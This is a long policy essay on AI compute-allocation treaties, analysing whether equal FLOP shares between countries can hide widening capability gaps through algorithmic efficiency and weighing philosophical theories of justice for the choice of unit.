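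Leading laboratories can search for such gains on a scale that few others can match. If OpenAI still used about half its compute for R&D at the end of 2025, that was about 850,000 H100-equivalents, over 100,000 times the limit of eight H100s in Barnett's exercise. Epoch AI estimates that the top laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that time, but it expects that their share may become much larger within a few years.

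### AI systems that do the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, which could make efficiency gains more concentrated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its own researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

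Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training. This is a single direct case of an AI system contributing to an efficiency gain.

The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, a team of a hundred would use $60 million a year, which is a small sum for OpenAI but a very large one for most universities.

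Anthropic's progress suggests that the spending pays off. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

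The effect on efficiency depends on how much of the earlier progress came from better methods. Suppose half did, and the contribution of compute has stayed the same. Methods would then have to contribute 2.8 times as much as before for total progress to run at 1.9 times its old rate. Because gains multiply from year to year, a 3× annual efficiency gain would become about 22× (3^2.8). With METR's lower figure of 1.4, it would become about 7×. These numbers are only illustrative, but a modest-looking acceleration in capability could create a large gap in effective compute between a company with such agents and one without.

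Other countries can buy access to the released agents, unless the seller excludes them, as American companies do with China. They can't buy access to the unreleased ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rough guess that AI companies use their own systems with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. Running agents is inference, so a budget that covered only training would not limit how much of this kind of research a country with many chips could do.

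### How far behind are the others?

Recent figures for China's lag seem to conflict. In October 2026, China Daily put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

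Both figures could be right, because a 3% difference in score can represent many months of progress on a test that the best models have nearly mastered, and much less on a harder one. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, while Ahmed's figure is an upper limit on what may happen. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese lag is also a rough guide to how far behind open models are.

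A lag in models can come from having less hardware as well as from a lag in methods. If training compute at the frontier still doubles every six months and methods improve 3× a year, effective compute there grows twelvefold a year, or about 6.4-fold over a nine-month lag. The American lead in chips by location, about 7 to 1, would explain that whole gap without any difference in methods. If methods improve 10× a year, the gap is about 16-fold, and chips leave a factor of 2.3 to be explained by methods, or roughly four months of progress in them. Assuming that each country's largest run is in proportion to its stock of chips, this suggests that methods reach China within months, faster than the lag in models would indicate.

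The true lag between countries may be longer than public comparisons show, because they leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's report on its Haiku model put the company's acceleration at about 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that the newer estimate of 1.9 includes more recent internal models.

China Daily reports that other Chinese developers are catching up with DeepSeek. If so, efficient methods seem to spread quickly within China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Comparable measurements of the lag are much harder to find for other countries. Many have no frontier developer to measure, although their citizens may use the same models as everyone else.

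### Using a model and training one

Access to a finished model can spread in a day, but the ability to train one takes years to build. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so a laboratory needs at least nine H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to load it. A university with 100 H800s could run the model for many users but would need more than three years to repeat the final training run.

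Some countries without a frontier developer could afford the chips. A country with the Diffusion Rule's quota of 49,901 H100s could have used the same number of chip-hours in 56 hours. It would still have needed the data, the engineers and the experience of earlier runs.

Under an effective-compute budget, inspectors could mistake access to another developer's model for more efficient methods. Suppose a country downloads DeepSeek's base model and repeats the post-training that turned it into R1. That stage took about a fifth of R1's total compute, so the country would match R1 with about a fifth of the FLOP and appear to have methods five times as efficient as DeepSeek's. Inspectors who accepted that figure would cut its physical allowance accordingly. If DeepSeek then stopped releasing its models, the country would have to do its own pre-training with an allowance set on the assumption that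 it could download a base model.

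## Can equal physical shares hide a widening capability gap?

If two countries train with equal amounts of FLOP, one can get more effective compute than the other only by using more efficient methods, and a treaty that counted FLOP would not record the difference. If a leader and a follower have the same fixed allowance every year and use it in the same way, the ratio of their effective compute equals the ratio of their efficiency gains. Whether that ratio grows depends on how quickly the follower gets the leader's methods.

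### Three paths for the ratio

In the simplest case, the follower copies everything after a fixed lag:

**Ratio = (yearly efficiency growth)^(lag in years)**

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The lag in methods alone is probably shorter, but this example assumes seven months. If methods improve 3× a year, the leader gets 3^(7/12), or 1.9, times as much effective compute from the same physical compute. If they improve 10× a year, it gets 3.8 times as much. In both cases, the ratio stays constant as long as the lag and the growth rate do.

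Now suppose the leader keeps some of its gains private. The two countries start with equal efficiency, but the leader's grows 3× a year and the follower's only 2×. The leader's efficiency is 2.3 times the follower's after two years, 7.6 times after five and 58 times after ten. The follower's lag also grows, from seven months in reaching the leader's one-year level to almost three years in reaching its five-year level.

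A shorter lag reduces the ratio. If growth is 3× a year, cutting the lag from seven months to two reduces the ratio from 1.9 to 1.2. But faster growth can offset this. If growth rose from 3× to 10× a year, the lag would have to fall below 3.3 months before the ratio dropped under 1.9. Growth does change. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

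### Who gets the gains

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Both happen at once, so by the time a small developer can match an earlier frontier model, a large developer has built a better one.

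The basic model assumes that every developer benefits equally from efficiency improvements. At any given date, performance then depends only on a developer's compute budget, and large developers stay ahead because their budgets are larger. Two countries with equal FLOP would have equal performance, so their equal shares would not hide a capability gap.

Pilz, Heim and Brown then drop this assumption. Large developers can hire the best researchers, make discoveries first and keep them secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread through leaks, parallel discoveries and people changing jobs, and the gap widens. Pilz, Heim and Brown don't estimate the size of this effect.

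In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated the separate effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores in a test of general knowledge and reasoning, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Equal FLOP would therefore remove most of the difference between the best models and the rest.

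The remaining differences can be large. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. That 26-fold difference is equivalent to three years of progress at 3× a year. But one developer's models also varied by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, and some of a developer's advantage may come from learning from larger models. Mertens and colleagues estimated a single advantage for each developer over the whole period, so their results are good evidence that private differences exist but cannot show whether those differences are growing.

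A difference in growth rates is hard to sustain if methods leak. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed share of its remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If both countries advance at steady speeds, the gap settles at:

**(leader's speed − speed of follower's own research) ÷ share of the gap closed per month**

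Gan applies this equation to a capability index, but it also works for the logarithm of efficiency. Suppose a leader's methods improve 3× a year and a follower's own research would give it 2×. If the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, as in Gan's main example, the ratio of their efficiencies settles at about 1.4 and never gets near 7.6. If it closes 2%, the ratio reaches 3.3 after five years and eventually settles at 5.4.

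Gan chose the 10.6%, rather than measuring it, to fit a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lag because there is less to copy as the gap closes. Still, the equation shows that an ever-growing ratio depends on a strong assumption, that either almost nothing leaks or the leaks don't increase as the follower has more to learn.

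### Would efficiency keep growing?

The growth rates of 3× and 10× come from years when developers were also greatly increasing their use of compute. Fixing the allowance could slow the growth of efficiency. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that better methods come from experiments, which need compute. In their model, efficiency grows in the long run only if experimental compute does. With a fixed allowance, the growth rate of efficiency would fall towards zero, and the ratio produced by a seven-month lag would fall towards one.

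An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the model. With its figures for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6× a year, efficiency would still grow about 1.35× a year under fixed compute. A leader seven months ahead would then have only 1.2 times the follower's effective compute. AI agents might take the place of additional researchers, and a budget that covers only training would not limit the use of those agents.

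If AI does enough of the research, progress could speed up even if no other input grows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that it would happen only if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think the effect is getting stronger.

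Suppose the follower copies nothing but has the same research process and, under equal shares, the same inputs as the leader. It will go through the same stages seven months later. Below this threshold, growth slows and the lead matters less each year. Above it, growth speeds up and the ratio widens, although the follower is still exactly seven months behind. A head start is then enough to widen the ratio, even without secrecy.

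### The argument for convergence

A growing ratio of effective compute need not mean a growing gap in what the models can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small, fixed budgets will approach the performance of the largest ones. They start from a published formula for loss in predicting text:

**loss = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7**

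C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the rest, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

In their example, a "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year. Each year, hardware becomes 1.4 times as efficient and methods 2.8 times, so the developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold. A frontier developer starts with the same budget but also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Under the formula, the gap in loss between them peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, even though the frontier developer then has more than 300,000 times as much effective compute. With an older formula, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

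The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the models available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were rapidly catching up with the best models on one benchmark. When they compared models by size instead, as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

They also point out a weakness in their argument. It assumes a model learns to imitate a fixed body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. Models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data can acquire skills that go beyond the text. In a contest, a tiny difference in loss might also decide who wins. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the formula for text prediction is a weaker guide to current models than to those of 2022.

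### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out which measures of performance lead to convergence. Let P(C) be performance as a function of effective compute. They require the function to be smooth and never to fall as compute rises. Two developers start with C₀, and their effective compute grows by factors of a and b a year, with b larger than a and both above 1. The measure is "meek" if, for all such a, b and C₀,

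**P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞**

In words, the gap eventually vanishes however much faster one developer's compute grows. They call a measure "mighty" if this fails. Their two main theorems are:

- If P has an upper bound, it is meek. Both developers approach the same ceiling, so the distance between them goes to zero.
- If P has no upper bound, it is meek exactly when P(C) ÷ log log C → 0, meaning that P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This theorem also requires the slope of P against log log C to move in only one direction eventually.

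The double logarithm appears because the first logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t log b and t log a, each plus a constant. Their ratio approaches log b ÷ log a, so the difference between their second logarithms approaches a fixed value. For growth rates of 3× and 2×, that value is about 0.46.

The function log log C grows very slowly. Increasing compute ten-billion-fold, from 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP, raises it by only 0.4 with natural logarithms. Most unbounded measures that people use grow faster, so they are mighty. A further theorem shows that the classification is the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. This is useful here because a fixed allowance might slow efficiency growth from exponential to a power of time.

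Loss is meek because it can't fall below its floor. (The definition assumes that higher is better, so it applies to the negative of loss.) Benchmark scores are meek because they can't exceed 100%, and error rates are meek because they can't fall below zero. But someone who cares about "nines of reliability", such as the difference between 99% and 99.9%, is measuring log(1 ÷ error rate). That measure is mighty because it rises in proportion to log C and has no ceiling.

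The length of task a model can complete also grows as its error rate falls. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and the model fails each with a small probability ε. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 ÷ ε, so halving the error rate doubles the task length, however low the error rate already is. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that task length grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, so doubling effective compute makes tasks about 37% longer. The estimate is based on only two model families, and the trend shows some signs of levelling off.

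Fogelson and colleagues connect the error rate to loss, which would give task length an exponent of about 0.155. The measured exponent is three times as large, so the connection between predicting text and completing tasks can't be that simple. Their classification doesn't depend on the exact exponent.

### One ratio, several gaps

Applying this to equal FLOP is an extension, since both papers model developers who invest different amounts. The extension is easy for private gains because compute growth enters the equations the same way whether it comes from money or methods, so b is 3 and a is 2.

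The theorems don't cover a fixed lag, where both countries' effective compute grows at the same rate. The gap is then P(rC) − P(C), where r is the constant ratio between them. If P is log C, the gap stays at log r, and if P is log log C, it shrinks toward zero as C grows. With a fixed lag, P therefore has to grow faster than log C for the gap to widen, a much stricter condition than growing faster than log log C. The table assumes that methods keep improving at a steady exponential rate.

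| Measure | Fixed lag | Private gains | Lag shrinking to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, benchmark score, error rate | Gap vanishes | Gap widens, then vanishes | Gap vanishes |
| log log C | Gap vanishes | Gap approaches a constant | Gap vanishes |
| Nines of reliability, or another measure proportional to log C | Gap stays constant | Gap widens steadily | Gap vanishes |
| Task length | Gap widens | Gap widens | Depends on how fast the lag shrinks |

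The same pair of models can appear in several rows. With the seven-month lag at 3× a year, and errors falling at the rate implied by the task-length estimate, the follower fails 1.34% of steps when the leader fails 1%. The leader can complete tasks of about 69 steps and the follower tasks of about 52. After 4.6 years, the leader fails 0.1% of steps and the follower 0.134%. Their per-step success rates now differ by 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.34, which looks like convergence. But they can now complete tasks of 693 and 518 steps, so the gap in task length has grown from 17 steps to 175, while the leader's tasks have stayed 34% longer than the follower's.

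These numbers are all correct. Both models would soon be equally useful for checking a short piece of code, but the leader's advantage would keep growing in absolute terms on a project that takes hundreds of steps without supervision.

With private gains, task lengths separate much faster. If both countries start with models that can do ten-hour tasks, after five years the leader's models can do tasks of about 121 hours and the follower's about 48. Even the gap in loss, calculated with the formula from *Meek Models*, would widen for a little over seven years, which is longer than a five-year treaty would last. It would not fall to half its peak until about year twenty.

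Benchmarks can also hide a widening gap because the gap peaks at a different time on each one. Fogelson and colleagues project METR's trend in task length for a frontier developer and one with a fixed budget. With their settings, the gap in success rates peaks at 34 percentage points in late 2026 for one-hour tasks and at 47 points around the start of 2028 for four-hour tasks. They present the projection as an illustration, and frontier models have since improved faster than it assumes. But it is plausible that as the gap closes on one task, a larger one opens on a harder task. Researchers who keep replacing easy benchmarks may therefore never see the convergence that the theorem guarantees on each benchmark.

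The gap in task length can also grow while the lag shrinks. At 3× a year, the leader's task length grows by about 65% a year, so the lag would have to shrink by about 39% a year to keep the gap in hours from growing. If the lag only halved every two years, a gap of 2.5 hours would double to about five hours after four years, even though the lag had fallen by three quarters.

A chess program's chance of beating a fixed opponent is a meek measure because it can't exceed 100%, but its chance of beating a rival that also keeps improving depends on their relative strength. If strength were proportional to effective compute, a leader with 1.9 times as much would win about 65% of games indefinitely. With private gains, it would win 88% after five years. Fogelson and colleagues say their theorems don't cover rewards that depend on rank. This is a large omission for two rival governments, which may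 care more about cyberattacks and defence than about scores on a fixed test.

### Months and points

A lag can also stay the same while the gap on a capability scale changes. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one. The table's gap for log C is therefore constant only if growth is steady.

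In early 2026, to take a real example, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. At the frontier's long-run trend of 14 points a year, four months would be worth fewer than 5 points. Either the frontier was moving faster than that trend, or averaging over a few uneven releases distorted one of the figures. A government that reported only the lag in months would make the gap seem smaller than one that reported only the points.

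### When the FLOP shares are unequal

Equal FLOP removes one important cause of widening. The capability formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k × log(FLOP) + b, usually credits better methods to b. An appendix considers progress that raises k, the return to extra compute. If two countries have the same methods, the capability gap between them is:

**k × log(ratio of their FLOP)**

If the two countries have unequal FLOP, a higher k widens the gap between them, even if both adopt the new method on the same day. A higher k has no effect if their FLOP is equal, because the logarithm is then zero. The appendix shows how this widening could happen but leaves measuring it to future work.

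The scaling curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models suggest how large the effect might be. Suppose one country has seven times as much FLOP as another, which is roughly the American lead over China when chips are counted by location. If both use LSTMs, an older type of network, the smaller country's removable loss is 14% higher than the larger country's. After both switch to Transformers, the difference grows to 20%. Both countries' models improve, but the larger country gains more from the same published idea.

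Without such scale-dependent methods, a fixed 7-to-1 division produces a fixed lag. If both countries share all improvements and efficiency grows 3× a year, the smaller country reaches any given level 21 months after the larger one. At 10× a year, it takes ten months. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay caused by having fewer chips, but it makes a lag in methods more damaging, because each month of missing methods reduces effective compute by a larger factor. If the smaller country also gets every method seven months late, the 7-to-1 ratio in FLOP becomes 13 to 1 in effective compute at 3× a year and 27 to 1 at 10×.

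Minimum run sizes can make small shares even less useful. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, improve sharply once a model reaches a certain level of performance. A country whose entire allowance is too small for the necessary run can't get the ability, however many smaller models it trains. The same problem affects research on methods that help only in large runs. If trying such a method takes 10^24 FLOP, a country with 10^26 FLOP a year could try it a hundred times, while a country with 10^24 would use its whole annual budget on one attempt.

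Even equal shares can fall below these minimums if there are many parties. Dividing 10^27 FLOP a year equally among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each about 5 × 10^24, or a seventh of what Meta used to pre-train Llama 3 405B. If the treaty allowed pooling, the 27 EU countries together could perform nearly four such runs a year. A country without partners would have the same share as each EU country but could not train a comparable model.

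### When the gap widens

Equal FLOP budgets hide a capability gap whenever one country has better methods. Whether the gap widens depends on how methods spread and how capability is measured. If the two countries' efficiency keeps growing at different exponential rates, the gap widens without limit on any measure that eventually grows faster than log log C, where C is effective compute. On a bounded measure, it widens only for a time. If one country trails the other by a fixed lag and growth is steady, the gap widens without limit only on measures that grow faster than log C, such as task length in hours. If the lag shrinks, the gap widens only on measures that grow fast enough to outweigh the shrinking.

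The fixed lag seems closest to what has happened so far, since methods have reached Chinese developers within months. If it continues, an equal division of FLOP would probably hide a growing difference in the length of tasks that each side's AI can do, though the ratio between those lengths would stay roughly constant. A growing ratio would be more worrying, but it would require either that laboratories stop nearly all leaks or that AI research accelerate without additional compute. Neither is established, though laboratories are becoming more secretive and AI is doing more of the research.

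The parties could track the gap without first agreeing on a measure of capability, because the delay between the leader and the follower reaching a given level is the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. With a fixed lag, the delay would stay at seven months. If efficiency grew 3× a year in the leader's country and 2× in the follower's, the follower would reach the leader's two-year level 14 months late and its four-year level 28 months late.

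## Which unit do theories of justice support?

Two countries that train with equal FLOP but get unequal effective compute may disagree about whether their shares were equal. Philosophers have had much the same dispute about people and incomes since the 1970s. Egalitarians agree that justice requires people to have equal amounts of something, but disagree about what that is. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) gave the debate its usual name. The main contributors wrote about people within one society, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to countries and chips.

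### From goods to abilities

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) imagines people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or goals. He argues that they would insist on equal basic rights and would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited everyone, especially the worst off. To decide who is worst off, he compares people's "primary goods", which any rational person would presumably want. Sen lists them as rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect.

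Compute isn't on that list, but like income it is useful for many different goals. Anyone who judges countries' shares by their chips or FLOP makes the same kind of comparison and leaves each country to decide what to use its AI for.

Sen objects that people need different amounts of the same goods, depending on their health, climate, location, working conditions and body size. A disabled person with an average income may be unable to get around, yet has no disadvantage by Rawls's measure. Sen calls it a kind of "fetishism" to value goods instead of what they do for people. He would compare people's "basic capabilities", such as the ability to move about, get enough to eat, find clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community.

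Turning compute into abilities for people takes several stages. Chips need power, staff and software to do useful work, developers need good methods to turn that work into a capable model, and people need to be able to use the model. A country could train an excellent medical model and help few patients because its clinics lack electricity or because the model handles the local language badly. A budget in effective compute adjusts only for the developers' methods. It comes closer to Sen's measure than a chip count does, but it still measures means rather than what people can do. The word "capability" is misleading here because Sen uses it for the capabilities of people, not of AI systems.

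Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, adds that goods can benefit people who do nothing with them. If a foreign laboratory uses AI to find a vaccine, a child who receives it is better off even if her own country has no compute, and no unit of compute would measure that benefit.

### Equal totals or equal gains

Sen also separates two kinds of equality that people easily confuse. Suppose a group is dividing a cake. A utilitarian wants the largest total benefit, so each slice goes to whoever would gain most from it. At the best division, one more slice would be worth the same to everybody. Someone who wants everyone to be equally well off would instead give more cake to people who gain little from each slice.

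The two rules give the same answer when people are alike, but otherwise they can conflict badly. In Sen's example, a "pleasure-wizard" gets twice as much utility from any income as a disabled person does. A utilitarian would give the wizard more money, so the disabled person would have less income and also get less utility from any given income.

The two rules also lead to different units of compute, if the capability of each country's model is what matters. Take the capability formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k × log(FLOP) + b, and suppose each country trains one model with its whole share. The capability it gains from a little more compute is then:

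**k ÷ FLOP**

The term for the quality of methods, b, has dropped out. If k is the same everywhere, the sum of the countries' capabilities is therefore highest when they all have equal FLOP, so a utilitarian would set shares in FLOP. Someone who wants countries to have equal capability would set shares in effective compute, because equal capability requires equal effective compute.

This depends on how benefit is measured. If the benefit is the length of task a model can complete, and that length grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, the total benefit is highest when a country with methods three times as efficient as its neighbour's gets 71% of their combined FLOP. The more efficient country is then the pleasure-wizard. Neither calculation is a good guide to benefits to people, since both ignore how many people live in each country and what they use the models for.

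### Paying for one's own talent

Ronald Dworkin argued for equality of resources. *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown, 2010) describes Dworkin's thought experiment, in which shipwrecked people bid for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells. The division is equal if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own.

Dworkin counts people's abilities among their resources, so giving countries equal chips or equal FLOP wouldn't by itself make their resources equal. *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (Arneson, 1989) gives the example of Smith, who needs expensive crutches, and Jones, who doesn't. If they have equal money, Smith spends most of his on crutches and has little left for anything else. Similarly, a country with poor methods would gladly exchange its FLOP and methods for those of a country with good methods, so equal FLOP would fail Dworkin's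 test.

Dividing up talents too, which might seem to follow, can leave talented people less able to live as they want than people without their talents. In the version Arneson describes, each of N people owns a 1/N share of everyone's working time. A talented person's time is valuable, so she has to pay a lot to buy it back. Dworkin called this "the slavery of the talented". In his example, which Brown quotes, a gifted farmer who outbids others for his own labour has wasted most of his clamshells if he then writes mediocre poetry.

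Effective compute could put an efficient country in a similar position. Suppose its gain of 3 comes from a better optimiser, which shortens training but leaves the finished model the same size, so inference takes as much compute as before. If the treaty multiplied all the country's FLOP by 3, including inference, its talent for training would leave it able to answer only a third as many of its citizens' questions as a country with the same effective share but no such gain.

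Dworkin's own solution is a form of insurance against lacking talent. People pay premiums as a rising percentage of what they actually earn, not what they could earn, so the farmer can afford to write poetry. But to receive a payout, they have to show that they couldn't earn more. A treaty could copy both rules. Inspectors would apply the multiplier only to the methods a country used in each run, and a country that wanted extra FLOP to make up for poor methods would have to show that it had tried to get better ones.

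Brown objects that the payout rule is hard on people with little talent, who would have to take the best-paid work they could do while the talented could choose among jobs. Weak countries might have the same complaint. To qualify for extra FLOP, they might have to adopt foreign methods they didn't want to depend on.

Christofidis (2004), in *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources*, disputes the slavery argument and denies that the auction would enslave the talented in particular. Countries also have less reason than people to complain of slavery, because a smaller allowance doesn't take away anyone's control over their own life. But countries can still reasonably object when an ability reduces their allowance for work where they can't use that ability.

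### Luck and choice

Dworkin wanted a distribution that was "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", in the phrases quoted in *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000). He thought people may end up richer because they work harder or save more, but not because they were born with more talent. Cohen thinks Dworkin drew the line in the wrong place, and that all that matters is whether people could have avoided their disadvantage.

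Cohen compares two people who need twice the usual resources to be as well off as everyone else. One has kidney failure and spends half of his money on dialysis. The other buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market. Cohen thinks the person with kidney failure has a claim of justice, but the shopper would be exploiting the people who paid for him.

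Countries with inefficient methods could be in either position. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, so a country that never had many chips had little chance to develop the newest methods. A country that had the money, chips and engineers but closed its research institute is more like the shopper.

Most cases mix choice and circumstance. DeepSeek may have become efficient partly because American export controls kept chips scarce. If a treaty then gave China fewer FLOP because of DeepSeek's efficiency, it would penalise China for coping well with a restriction it hadn't chosen. Cohen faces the same difficulty with grumpy people, who need extra resources to cheer up and may or may not be to blame for their temper.

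Rawls thought it impracticable to reward effort, because nobody can separate effort from the luck of finding it easy. Cohen replies that this difficulty doesn't justify giving no reward, since a partial reward is possible. The parties to a treaty could likewise give partial credit for efficiency. If two countries divided FLOP in proportion to 1 ÷ √gain, the one with a gain of 3 would get 37% and the one with a gain of 1 would get 63%.

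### When the claimants are countries

A useful difference between a country's methods and a person's talents is that others can copy the methods. Engineers can learn a training method from a paper, whereas no agency, as Arneson points out, could give everybody the same talents.

Responsibility, though, is harder to assign to a country than to a person. A country's government may have neglected AI research for twenty years, but a child born there last year had no part in that decision. She has a claim to compensation if Cohen's rule applies to her, but may have none if it applies to the country.

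Rawls took the second view in *The Law of Peoples*, his 1999 book on international justice. In an example quoted in the Mises Review, two countries start about equally wealthy. One builds up its industry and the other prefers a quieter, more pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls holds that it owes the second nothing, provided both peoples were free to decide. The reviewer asks why the same reasoning wouldn't protect a hard-working person from taxes at home. That is a fair question, and one could also ask why a person's birthplace should matter when Rawls thinks her parents' class should not.

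The difference arises because the negotiators in Rawls's international thought experiment represent peoples rather than persons, and only peoples with liberal or decent institutions, as Pogge notes in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*. Many who share this approach believe that citizens owe each other something close to equality but owe foreigners much less. *Duties to Burdened Societies* (Pedersen 2016) calls this position internationalist. Internationalists could still accept equal shares in a treaty as a fair bargain between governments, but they would not need to correct those shares for every difference in methods.

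Bargaining power alone wouldn't make the result just. Rawls says that giving people shares according to their "threat advantage" isn't a conception of justice. He also requires principles to be general, with no descriptions rigged to pick out particular people. A country that insisted on a reference algorithm to make its own multiplier look small would violate at least the spirit of this rule.

### What counting efficiency would reward

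The best argument for counting efficiency is that the leading countries developed their methods with hardware they had before any treaty. If every country received equal FLOP from the day the treaty began, the leaders would keep the benefit of many years of unequal FLOP. Their present citizens mostly inherited those methods, as a rich family's children inherit money.

The main argument against a budget in effective compute is that it weakens the incentive to do AI research. Suppose a treaty allows each country 12 × 10^26 effective FLOP. A country with a gain of 3, meaning that each real operation counts as 3 effective FLOP, may perform 4 × 10^26 real operations. If its researchers raise the gain to 4, it may perform only 3 × 10^26, and it can't train a better model than before. The country would need a quarter less hardware and electricity, but governments and companies mostly pay for AI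 research because they want better models.

The result is slightly different if the parties fix total FLOP and divide it so that everyone has equal effective compute. Two countries with equally good methods that share 100 units of FLOP would each have 50 units of effective compute. If one country then doubles its efficiency, it gets 33 units of FLOP and the other gets 67, which gives both 67 units of effective compute. The innovator gains 17 units of effective compute, compared with 50 under equal FLOP, and the other country also gains 17 without improving its methods. With ten countries instead of two, the innovator's effective compute would rise by only about 5%.

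Neglect has the opposite effect. If one of the two countries lost its best engineers and its efficiency halved, it would receive 67 units of FLOP. The other would be left with 33, and would lose a third of its effective compute because the first country, like Cohen's shopper, was careless.

The next table compares several rules for two countries that share 100 units of FLOP, one with a gain of 3 and the other with a gain of 1.

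| Rule | FLOP (efficient country / other) | Effective compute (efficient country / other) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal FLOP | 50 / 50 | 150 / 50 |
| Partial credit (1 ÷ √gain) | 37 / 63 | 110 / 63 |
| Equal effective compute | 25 / 75 | 75 / 75 |
| Equal FLOP, total halved | 25 / 25 | 75 / 25 |
| Equal FLOP, methods shared | 50 / 50 | 150 / 150 |

Equalizing effective compute takes 75 units from the efficient country and gives the other only 25. An egalitarian might accept that loss if there were no other way to help the weaker country, but there are at least two.

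The parties could adjust FLOP budgets for global progress in methods but ignore differences between countries. If the methods available to everyone became twice as efficient, the parties would halve every country's FLOP budget. Total effective compute then wouldn't grow just because methods improved, and each country would keep the benefit of its own innovations. However, the weaker country would still have only a third of the stronger one's effective compute.

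Adjusting the FLOP limit for algorithmic progress could make the weaker country worse off if inspectors counted the leader's secret methods as worldwide progress. Suppose the leader's methods improve 3× a year and a follower's only 2×. If the treaty cut everyone's FLOP to a third of the previous year's level, the follower would lose a third of its effective compute each year. The adjustment should therefore count only published methods that all the parties can use.

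Alternatively, the efficient country could share its methods and keep its allowance. Cohen's theory supports this quite directly. He says that someone with an unavoidable disadvantage can ask for help in overcoming it, and can ask for compensation instead only if compensation would cost less. Copying a training method usually costs far less than tripling a country's chips and electricity. Rawls could accept this option too, because the efficient country's reward would come with a benefit to the worse off.

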